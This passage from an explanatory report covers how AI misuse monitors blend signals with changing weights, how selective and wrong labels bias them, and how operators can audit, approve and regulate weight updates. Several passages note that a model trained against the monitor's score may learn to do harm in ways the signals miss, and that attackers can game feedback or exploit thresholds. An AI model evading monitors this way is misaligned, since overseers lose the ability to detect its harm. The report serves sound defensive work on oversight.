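up to a maximum of 1, and keep Hedge's usual guarantee. The probability is highest for an even split and close to zero when the vote is unanimous.

This rule would break the loop in the invented service. With shares of 0.7 and 0.3, a session where only A or only B fires has a review probability of about 0.84. Even if B's share fell to 1%, reviewers would read about 4% of the sessions where only B fires, or 20 a day. Inverse-probability weighting would then correct for the low rate.

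The reviews most useful for training an aggregator differ from those that catch the most harm. The rule would request about 590 reviews a day for the 700 sessions where one signal fires. If the operator cut these to 200 proportionally, 57 would go to A's sessions and 143 to B's, and reviewers would catch about 5.7 harmful sessions a day instead of 15. The guarantee would also no longer hold.

Regret also ignores harm that every monitor misses, so the rule almost never asks for the labels that would reveal it.

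*Sentra-Guard* (Hasan, Mehedi and colleagues, 2025), a guard for language models, uses a similar rule. It combines a classifier, a comparison with known attacks and a general-purpose language classifier in a fixed weighted sum, and blocks prompts that score above a threshold. It sends a prompt to a reviewer if the score is close to the threshold or the signals disagree, and treats the rest as benign. Prompts that reviewers confirm as harmful go into the library of known attacks. Hasan and colleagues report that adding 500 new attacks in this way raised recall (the detection rate) by 4.2% and cut false positives by 11%.

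Sentra-Guard would probably send B's sessions to a reviewer, since the signals disagree about them. But an attack that all three signals confidently pass never reaches a reviewer or enters the library. Reviewers don't see confident blocks either, so the system may keep raising the same false alarms.

### What fraud investigators' labels are good for

Banks have dealt with selective labels for much longer. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) studied more than 75 million online card payments, about 0.2% of them fraudulent. Each day a model ranks the payments, and investigators phone the owners of the riskiest cards. These calls produce labels quickly, but only for a few payments. Other labels come later, when customers dispute payments they did not make. If a payment goes undisputed for long enough, the bank assumes it was genuine.

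The table shows results for 2014–2015, assuming that investigators check 100 cards a day and the late labels take a week.

| What the model learned from | Fraudulent cards among 100 checked | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators' verdicts | 32 | 0.87 |
| Late labels | 25 | 0.94 |
| Both, pooled in one model | 25 | 0.91 |
| Both, in two models with averaged scores | 37 | 0.94 |
| Immediate labels for every payment (hypothetical) | 30 | 0.96 |

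The model trained on investigators' verdicts had the worst overall ranking but found more fraud than the one trained on late labels. Its training data consisted of suspicious payments, the kind that are candidates for the day's 100 checks. In the pooled model, the late labels outweighed the verdicts because there were far more of them. Selective labels can therefore be very useful for choosing among cases that a monitor already suspects, even though they are a poor guide to the rest of the traffic.

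The best system also needed the late labels, which do not depend on the model's alarms. AI monitoring often lacks such labels. A cardholder may notice a strange payment on a statement, but someone whose password an agent copied may never find out. Labeling every unreported session benign after a month would therefore mislabel many of the monitor's misses.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues also tried adapting the weights of their two models each day, based on each model's accuracy the day before. None of these methods clearly beat a plain average. Even choosing the best weight for each day in hindsight barely improved the results, and that weight averaged about 0.52. They observed that a model with a very low weight has little chance to request labels that could raise that weight again, and the same is true of Signal B.

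Reweighting the investigators' verdicts cut the number of fraudulent cards found from 32 to 26 per 100. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues explain that investigators were most likely to check risky payments, so the correction gave the least weight to the examples most like the fraud the model had to find. The reweighted model also used a different type of random forest, which may account for part of the drop. When the researchers instead selected labels at random from payments above €500, reweighting helped.

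This result does not count against inverse-probability weighting combined with random reviews. The bank checked only the highest-ranked cards, so most payments had no real chance of being checked and weighting could not correct for their absence. Random checks would have supplied the missing cases, but *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2015) says it would not be acceptable to have investigators check many possibly uninteresting payments. The later paper adds that investigators would ignore such requests, because each one would leave a riskier payment unchecked. An AI company that wants random reviews may have to set aside staff time for them.

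### Runaway loops in predictive policing

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) shows how far such a loop can go, using a model city with one police officer and two areas. An urn contains red balls for one area and black balls for the other. Each day, a ball is drawn at random and the officer goes to the area that matches its colour. The ball then goes back into the urn, along with another of the same colour if the officer finds a crime.

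If both areas have the same crime rate, the urn settles on a random mixture that depends on the balls it started with, rather than on an even split. If the rates are 10% and 11%, the share of visits to the second area eventually approaches 100%, although it has only 52% of the crime. In simulations based on data from Oakland, California, the officer ended up going only to the area with the most recorded incidents, although the estimated crime rates justified only 57% or 61% of visits there, depending on the comparison area.

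Reports from residents reduce the error because they arrive regardless of where the officer goes. When Ensign and colleagues' formula gives equal weight to reports and to crimes the officer discovers, it sends the officer to the 11% area 53.6% of the time, close to the correct 52.4%. This assumes that residents of both areas report crime at its true rate. The error is larger when the crime rates differ more. In monitoring, complaints from users and outside victims could reduce the error in the same way if the people affected notice the harm.

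Their other remedy discards some of the records. If the officer spends 90% of days in one area, the system ignores 90% of the crimes the officer finds there and 10% of those found in the other area. On average, this has the same effect as inverse-probability weighting, and in the simulations the urn appeared to converge on the correct split. Only the input data changes, so the prediction software can stay as it is. In AI monitoring, though, discarding confirmed harmful sessions would be wasteful, and weighting them keeps more of the information.

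The analogy is imperfect because every area in the urn model keeps some chance of a visit, while a session below a monitor's threshold has no chance of review. Ensign and colleagues also want visits in proportion to crime, but an operator who wants to catch the most harm should send reviewers to the riskiest sessions. The danger is that the monitor stops learning about the other sessions.

### When the labels themselves are wrong

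The example so far assumes that reviewers label every session they see correctly, but they may defer to the monitor's score. The fraud investigators could also see the scores, but they phoned the cardholder as well, while a reviewer of an agent session may have only the transcript. Suppose deference leads reviewers to call 5% of the 185 benign alarms harmful. That adds about nine false cases a day to the 15 real ones, so 38% of the "harmful" labels are wrong. Because these errors agree with the monitor, an online aggregator would give more weight to the signals that caused the false alarms. Hiding the score until the reviewer has given a verdict and mixing in some unflagged sessions would help.

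A language model can label every session, which removes the selection problem. But if it wrongly labels 1% of benign sessions harmful, the invented service's labels would include about 1,000 false cases a day and at most 20 real ones. As with GPT-4's feedback in AEGIS, the aggregator would also favour signals that agree with the labeller, whether or not those signals are right. Having the language model suggest sessions for people to review is safer.

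Random errors do less damage than consistent ones. Suppose reviewers give the wrong verdict with probability *e*, whatever the session. A session with a true chance *p* of being harmful then gets the label "harmful" with probability

*e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*

which still rises with *p*. At an error rate of 5%, A's sessions get that label 11.75% of the time and B's 5.9%. The order is correct, though A's sessions now appear only twice as risky as B's instead of 7.5 times, and the aggregator needs more labels to tell them apart. If reviewers always mistake B's kind of harm for harmless activity, no number of labels will reveal it.

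Sprejer and colleagues tested this with their simulated raters of chatbot answers. They replaced some of the raters with versions that added random errors of about three points on a ten-point scale, rated up to two points too high or too low, or avoided extreme scores. The fitted aggregators' R² stayed above 0.50 when 30% of the raters made random errors, but fell below 0.40 when half of the raters had either of the other distortions. Avoiding extreme scores lowered R² the most.

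Part of that damage would not matter to a monitor, because shifting or compressing every score lowers R² without changing the order of the answers. Reviewers' yes-or-no verdicts have no scale to compress, so the closest equivalent is a reviewer who consistently misjudges one kind of session. That error can change the ranking, and the experiment did not test it.

Users and attackers can also produce misleading feedback deliberately. They can file false reports, or they can create harmless activity that sets off a signal, so that honest reviewers keep marking its alarms as false and the signal's weight falls. An operator can limit how much any account, or group of related accounts, affects the weights, and can set a minimum weight for each signal.

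Developers may create a different loop by training the monitored model on the monitor's score. If training penalises high scores, the model may learn to avoid harmful actions, or it may learn to carry them out in ways that the signals miss. Suppose confirmed harm drops from 15 sessions a day to three after such training. Developers cannot tell from the monitor's own records whether the other 12 stopped happening or just stopped setting off A. A signal that developers keep out of training gives some independent evidence, and so do reviews of unflagged sessions.

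### Which loops affect fixed blends

A hand-tuned blend with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 misses the same five sessions a day as an online one. Its advantage is that B's weight stays at 0.3 instead of falling towards zero, so if the signals have graded scores, a session with a weak signal from A and a strong one from B can still raise an alarm. But the engineers who tune it read the same case files, and if every confirmed incident involved A, they may well lower B's weight at the next review.

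A frozen learned aggregator picks up the bias when engineers fit it to past alarms, and again each time they refit it. They can reduce the bias by including cases that do not come from the monitor's alarms, such as outside reports or staged attacks where only B fires.

Wrong labels don't change a fixed blend's weights, so Sprejer and colleagues left plain averages out of the corrupted-label test. Wrong labels can still mislead an operator who uses them to measure false alarms or set the threshold. Attackers who shape feedback gain little until someone refits the blend on it, and that delay gives staff time to notice something odd.

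Training the monitored model on the score affects every kind of aggregator. The model may even learn to evade a fixed blend more easily, because the blend's weights stay the same throughout training. An online aggregator could shift weight to signals that still work, but only if reviewers found some of the harm that the other signals now miss.

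## Auditing a monitor whose weights change

When a monitor's weights change, the same behaviour can raise an alarm one week and none the next. The agent that copied customer passwords to an outside server had a risk score of 1.46, above the threshold of 1.2. If the probe's weight later fell from 0.5 to 0.3, an identical session would score 1.18 and probably go unreviewed. An internal or external auditor needs to find out which weights were in use, why they changed and whether the change helped.

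### Which weights produced this alarm?

An auditor can answer this by recalculating the score, provided the operator has logged everything that went into it. For each session, the log needs:

- the value of every signal, with a note of any that did not run
- the version of each signal and the constants that put it on a common scale
- the version of the weights and the threshold
- the score and the action that followed

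The log has to record each signal's scaling as well as its weight, because both affect the signal's influence. For an algorithm like Hedge, which picks one monitor at random, the log also has to record which one it picked. Ten signals at four bytes each take up only 4 megabytes a day for 100,000 sessions. Transcripts are much larger and may contain private data, so an operator may delete them sooner. After that, an auditor can still check the arithmetic but not whether the session was harmful.

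With a weighted sum, the auditor can also see how much each signal contributed. In the billing example, the probe added 0.70, the classifier 0.16 and the earlier warnings 0.60. The score would still have been 1.30 without the classifier, enough for an alarm, but removing either the probe or the earlier warnings would have brought it below the threshold of 1.2.

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* proposes putting this breakdown in a "decision certificate" for users, reviewers and auditors. In its sample certificate, a score of 0.61 consists of 0.28 for drift from the user's stated purpose, 0.22 for sensitive information and 0.11 for declining refusals. The certificate also gives the policy version and a short summary, for example that drift had been rising since the fourth turn. It leaves out the exact thresholds because attackers could use them to avoid triggering an alarm.

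An auditor needs more than the certificate, because different weights and signals can produce the same contribution. A contribution of 0.28 could come from a weight of 0.35 on a signal of 0.8, or from a weight of 0.7 on a signal of 0.4. The breakdown is also unreliable if the signals are inaccurate. The project detects refusals with a list of keywords, and on 200 conversation excerpts this signal agreed with the safety model Llama Guard 3 only 11.5% of the time. The two do not measure quite the same thing, but a decline in refusals listed on a certificate may reflect a change in wording rather than in the model's willingness to help.

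Gao published a replay that recalculates reported results from saved scores. An audit before publication found that the saved threshold files defined an alarm as a score at or above the threshold, while the statistical guarantee required a score strictly above it. No test score equalled its threshold, so no decision changed. But because the replay starts from saved scores, it cannot reveal a mistake in how the software computed the signals.

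### Why did the weights change?

To explain a change in the weights, the operator also has to log the labels. Each entry needs the verdict, the reviewer, the time the label reached the algorithm and the session's chance of being reviewed. Arrival time matters because a late label updates different weights from the ones that scored the session.

With online logistic regression, the total change in a weight is the sum of the steps that individual labels caused. Suppose the step size is 0.1 and a reviewer marks a session benign after the aggregator gave it a 20% chance of harm. If the probe's logit was 1.39, the probe's weight falls by

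0.1 × 0.2 × 1.39 ≈ 0.028

Fewer than ten such verdicts would take the weight from 0.5 to 0.3. An auditor can add up the steps by account or by reviewer, and might find that one customer's sessions caused most of the drop. The same method works for Hedge, because each label lowers the logarithm of a monitor's weight by the step size times the monitor's loss.

The sums do not show what would have happened without those labels. Each step depends on the weights at that moment, so removing one label changes all the later steps. To find that out, the auditor has to rerun the algorithm from the last good version without the suspect labels. For an aggregator that engineers refit on a schedule, this means fitting it again without the suspect cases.

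Even an exact rerun can't fully show what would have happened with different weights, because the monitor would have sent different sessions to reviewers, and nobody has labels for those. The log also doesn't show whether a verdict was right. An hour is better spent having a second reviewer judge the 20 sessions whose labels moved the weights most, without seeing the first verdicts, than checking 20 random ones.

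### Would a frozen blend have done better?

The most direct test is a shadow run, where a frozen blend scores the same live sessions as the current monitor but takes no action. Comparing the monitor with last week's weights shows whether the latest update helped, and comparing it with the original weights shows whether online learning has helped at all. A third shadow, refitted every month, would test whether continual updates do better than scheduled ones.

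The comparison favours the live monitor unless reviewers also read the sessions that only the shadow flagged. Suppose each monitor flags 200 sessions a day, and 160 of these are flagged by both. Reviewers find 13 harmful sessions among the 160 and two among the 40 that only the live monitor flagged. The live monitor then has 15 confirmed cases and the shadow has 13, however many harmful sessions are in the shadow's 40 unread ones.

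A fair test takes 240 reviews a day, with reviewers unaware of which system chose each session. If the live monitor finds two harmful sessions a day that the shadow misses, and the shadow finds one that the live monitor misses, the operator needs a little over three weeks for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If the difference is one session every five days, which was the gap between the best weights and equal weights for two signals, the test could easily take more than a year. By then an online aggregator would have changed its weights many times.

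A shadow run cannot show how attackers would have responded to the frozen blend. Attackers adapt to the monitor that blocks them, so a shadow blend that uses signals the live monitor gives little weight may look better than it would if it were live. The shadow also cannot score the rest of a session that the live monitor stops halfway.

Sealed tests avoid some of these problems. The operator keeps some labelled cases out of all aggregator training and runs every new version on them. Engineers also need to limit how much each test reveals, because repeated testing can lead to overfitting to these cases.

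Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, developed a search with such a limit for the written instructions of a language model that blocks attacks. The search checks each new set of instructions as follows:

1. It calculates a cautious upper limit on the share of attacks missed, using training data. If this exceeds the operator's limit, it rejects the instructions without touching the sealed attacks.
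2. Otherwise, it makes the same calculation on the sealed attacks. If that result is lower, it reports only the training figure, so the search learns nothing except that the check succeeded.
3. If the check fails, it reports a rounded figure from the sealed attacks and uses up part of a fixed budget.

The search ends when the budget runs out. In tests on four datasets, the method kept missed attacks within the chosen limits on new cases. Jawad and colleagues did not test blend weights, but their procedure needs only a list of which attacks each version missed, so it could also work for weights.

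A simpler method works when the versions do not depend on the sealed results, as with an online aggregator that learns only from deployment labels and that engineers do not adjust after each test. The operator can then divide the permitted chance of error among all the versions. To show with 95% confidence that all 52 weekly versions in a year miss at most 5% of attacks, a test needs 136 independent attacks with no misses, compared with 59 for a single version.

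Sealed test cases also go out of date, because new kinds of attack may be missing from the set. Passing every test shows only that a version can catch attacks like the ones in the set.

### How much harm does the monitor miss?

In the invented service, the monitor misses five of 20 harmful sessions a day. The alarms alone can't show this, so an auditor might read a random sample of the 99,800 sessions that raised no alarm. If *n* randomly sampled sessions contain no harm, the 95% upper limit on the harmful share is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*. The table converts such limits to sessions a day.

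| Random unflagged sessions reviewed | Harmful sessions found | 95% upper limit on daily misses |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 100 |
| 60,000 | 0 | 5 |
| 60,000 | 3 | 13 |

If a sample of 3,000 sessions contains no harmful ones, the auditor can put the harmful share at no more than 0.1%, which still allows 100 missed sessions a day. The monitor catches 15 a day, so the auditor could conclude only that it detects at least 13% of harmful sessions. Even if the monitor missed 50 a day, ten times the true number, a sample of 3,000 would contain none of them 22% of the time.

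The auditor needs about 60,000 clean reviews to bring the limit down to the true share of 0.005%, which would take all 200 daily reviews for 300 days. The attempt would probably fail, because a sample that size contains three harmful sessions on average and has only a 5% chance of containing none. After finding three, the auditor could say that the monitor misses at most 13 sessions a day.

A monitor is harder to audit when its weights change, because each version gets fewer reviews. If the weights change every week and all 200 daily reviews go to random unflagged sessions, each version gets 1,400 reviews. Finding no misses in those reviews would show only that the version misses no more than about 210 sessions a day. The auditor can pool reviews from different weeks by rescoring the old sessions with the current weights, using the logged signals. The pooled sample then shows how the current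 version would have done on past traffic, provided the aggregator did not learn from the labels in those reviews.

Targeted reviews of a neglected signal cannot replace this sample, because they cannot establish an upper limit on the harm that every signal misses. Staged attacks have a similar gap, because they measure detection only of attacks the testers thought of.

### What a threshold guarantee covers

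Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use a method called conformal risk control to set an alarm threshold with a statistical guarantee. It needs labelled calibration cases that come from the same source as the traffic the monitor will face. To limit false alarms, the operator scores *n* benign cases and counts the number *k* that a candidate threshold would flag. The threshold is acceptable if

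(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the highest false alarm rate the operator will allow. The operator then picks the lowest acceptable threshold, because it catches the most harm. With 10,000 benign sessions and a limit of 0.185%, that is the lowest threshold that flags no more than 17 of them.

The formula comes from a ranking argument. If the next benign session comes from the same source as the calibration sessions, it is equally likely to take any place in the combined ranking of *n* + 1 sessions. It would raise an alarm if it ranks among the *k* + 1 highest, so the chance of an alarm is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1).

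The guarantee holds on average over the calibration samples the operator might have drawn, so any one sample could give a false alarm rate above the limit. Schirmer and colleagues also test a stricter version that keeps the rate under the limit with a chosen probability. For a 95% probability, an exact calculation would allow 11 flagged sessions out of 10,000 instead of 17.

The same method can limit missed harm if the calibration cases are harmful and *k* counts the misses. A limit of 5% needs at least 19 harmful cases and a threshold low enough to catch all of them, even if that causes many false alarms. The cases also have to be representative of the harmful sessions in deployment. If they all come from earlier alarms, they are probably easier to detect than the harm the monitor missed, and the true miss rate could be well above 5%.

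A monitor can have a valid guarantee on false alarms and still miss too much to be useful. Schirmer and colleagues tested their monitor on mathematical reasoning and on conversations with attackers, and false alarms stayed within the limits. On one set of harmful exchanges, the monitor caught nearly all the harm because it used a signal trained for that task. On another set, with Llama Guard, it caught less than 80%. On a small model's mathematics, at a false alarm rate near 30%, the monitor detected more than 90% of wrong answers when it used a separate checking model, but only about half when it used the small model's own confidence.

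Every calibration score depends on the weights, so the guarantee on the false alarm rate no longer holds when they change. Suppose an update raises every weight by 10% and leaves the threshold at 1.2. A session that used to score 1.10 now scores 1.21 and raises an alarm. The ranking of sessions is the same, but the false alarm rate is higher. An operator who has logged the signals can fix this by rescoring the calibration sessions and resetting the threshold, as long as the new weights were not trained on those sessions.

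The guarantee also no longer holds if traffic changes, even if the weights stay the same. If a university starts a computer security course, its students' harmless exercises may set off many more alarms than the calibration sessions did. The operator then needs new calibration cases. The guarantee on missed harm likewise no longer holds if attackers change their methods, and new harmful cases are much harder to collect than harmless ones.

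Gao's "Operational Validity Contract" has eight fields for writing down what a claim about a monitor covers. The table applies them to the invented service.

| Field | What it specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The event to detect or predict | An agent copies private data to an outside server |
| Observability | What a comparison monitor without activations can see at that moment | The transcript so far |
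| Identity | What must not appear in both training and test data | The user's account |
| Timing | When the monitor reads the score | Before each command runs |
| Unit | What counts as one alarm opportunity for the budget | A whole session |
| Comparator | The rival monitor, its data and its computing power | A transcript classifier |
| Calibration | The cases and rule that set the threshold | Last week's benign sessions |
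| Cost | Delay, memory, review time and harm from false alarms | 200 reviews a day |

If an operator changes one of these fields, evidence for the old claim supports the new one only with an extra assumption. For example, a monitor that met its limit per step may not meet it per session. Gao ties each claim to a particular score as well as a contract, and the weights are part of the score. Each update to an online aggregator's weights therefore creates a new claim, even if all eight fields stay the same. Gao also distinguishes between showing that a probe ranks cases well and showing that its alarms are fit for use. The evidence did not meet the second standard for any of the paper's four monitoring tasks.

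### Who could have stopped the change?

An operator can limit how far the weights move without a person's approval. Suppose no weight may change by more than 0.02 a day. An attacker who uses misleading feedback to push the probe's weight from 0.57 to zero then needs 29 days, which gives staff time to notice. But if the probe stops working, the aggregator also takes 29 days to stop relying on it. A daily limit still allows a large change over a month, so the operator also needs to limit the total distance from the last weights a person approved.

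An approval gate tests each new version of the monitor before it goes live. If the gate compares each version only with the one before it, small losses can accumulate. For example, if it accepts any version whose detection rate is at most two percentage points below the previous version's, ten updates could all pass and still lower detection from 75% to 55%. With 20 harmful sessions a day, the monitor would then catch 11 instead of 15.

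Drug researchers call this kind of gradual decline "bio-creep". Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for medical software that manufacturers update after approval. A new version could be up to five percentage points worse in sensitivity (the detection rate) or specificity (the share of healthy people it correctly clears) if it was better in the other. The table gives the average of sensitivity and specificity at the end of three simulations, under four approval rules.

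| Proposed updates | Never update | Compare with latest version | Compare with original | Compare with every approved version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly getting worse | 79% | 72% | 78% | 78% |
| Improving at first, then alternating | 70% | 80% | 75% | 80% |
| Retrained on more and more data | 63% | 96% | 96% | 95% |

In the first simulation, each proposed update made one measure 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, and the measure that got worse alternated. Each update looked acceptable when compared with the latest version, so using that comparison as the rule led to about nine approvals and a loss of seven points. Comparing with the original version prevented this, but it did badly in the second simulation because it allowed updates that undid earlier improvements. Comparing with every approved version worked in both simulations.

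In the third simulation, the strictest approval rule ended almost level with the others but averaged only 84% over the run, compared with 92.5% for approving every update without a test. Never updating was much worse than either.

These results assume patients do not change over time. Feng and colleagues also simulated conditions in which versions took turns being better, and proposals that were worse on average sometimes looked like improvements. The strict rule approved some of them and finished at 63%, compared with 77% for software that never changed. This failure matters for AI monitors because drift is the main reason to change their weights. A follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), presents approval rules for data that shift over time. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could review the whole system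 every couple of years and leave smaller updates to an automatic gate.

If a bad version is deployed, the operator can roll back to an earlier one. Restoring the weights alone may not work, because the scaling constants and threshold have to match them. The learning algorithm must also discard the labels that caused the problem, or it will learn the same weights again. The earlier version may also be out of date, for instance if its probe was trained on a model the company has since replaced. After a rollback, staff can use the log to rescore the sessions that the bad version handled and review any that the restored version flags.

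### Rules for algorithms that keep changing

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has detailed guidance on changes of this kind for manufacturers of medical devices that use AI. The latest edition is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes along with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again each time.

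The three parts of a plan describe the intended changes, set out how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The previous edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), explicitly includes devices that update themselves automatically. It recommends setting criteria for acceptable performance in advance, testing on data not used to develop the algorithm, and telling users that the device has a plan and what has changed.

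The guidance is not binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. A significant change outside the plan probably needs a new application, and FDA can seize a device whose manufacturer departs from the plan. US law also has a safeguard against one form of bio-creep. A manufacturer can often get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change plan, the comparison must use the version FDA authorised before any changes under the plan.

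Medical devices that learn continually remain unusual. Manufacturers generally lock their devices after authorisation, according to *AEGIS: an operational infrastructure for post-market governance of adaptive medical AI under US and EU regulatory frameworks* (2026), which is unrelated to NVIDIA's AEGIS. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* reports that China's medical device regulator did not allow devices to learn while in use. Under the rules it describes, new training data count as a major change if they make a statistically significant difference to performance. A harmful change could therefore be classed as minor if the test set is too small for the drop in performance to reach statistical significance.

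The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a similar provision for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A system that keeps learning does not need a new assessment for changes that its provider described at the first official assessment. Providers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later learning, and high-risk systems must record events automatically.

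In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance to US banks on statistical models. They recommended independent checks by people with enough influence to get a model changed. They also recommended testing an adjusted model alongside the original against actual outcomes, much like a shadow run.

None of these rules was written for the weights of an AI company's monitor. The FDA guidance would apply if the monitor were part of a medical device, and the EU provision if it were part of a high-risk system. A monitor that looks for misuse of a general-purpose model would not normally be part of either. It is unclear whether any AI company has its own policy on changing these weights. A company that wanted one could adapt the FDA's approach by having someone outside the monitoring team approve, before the first update, the learning algorithm, the limits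 on weight changes and the tests for new versions.
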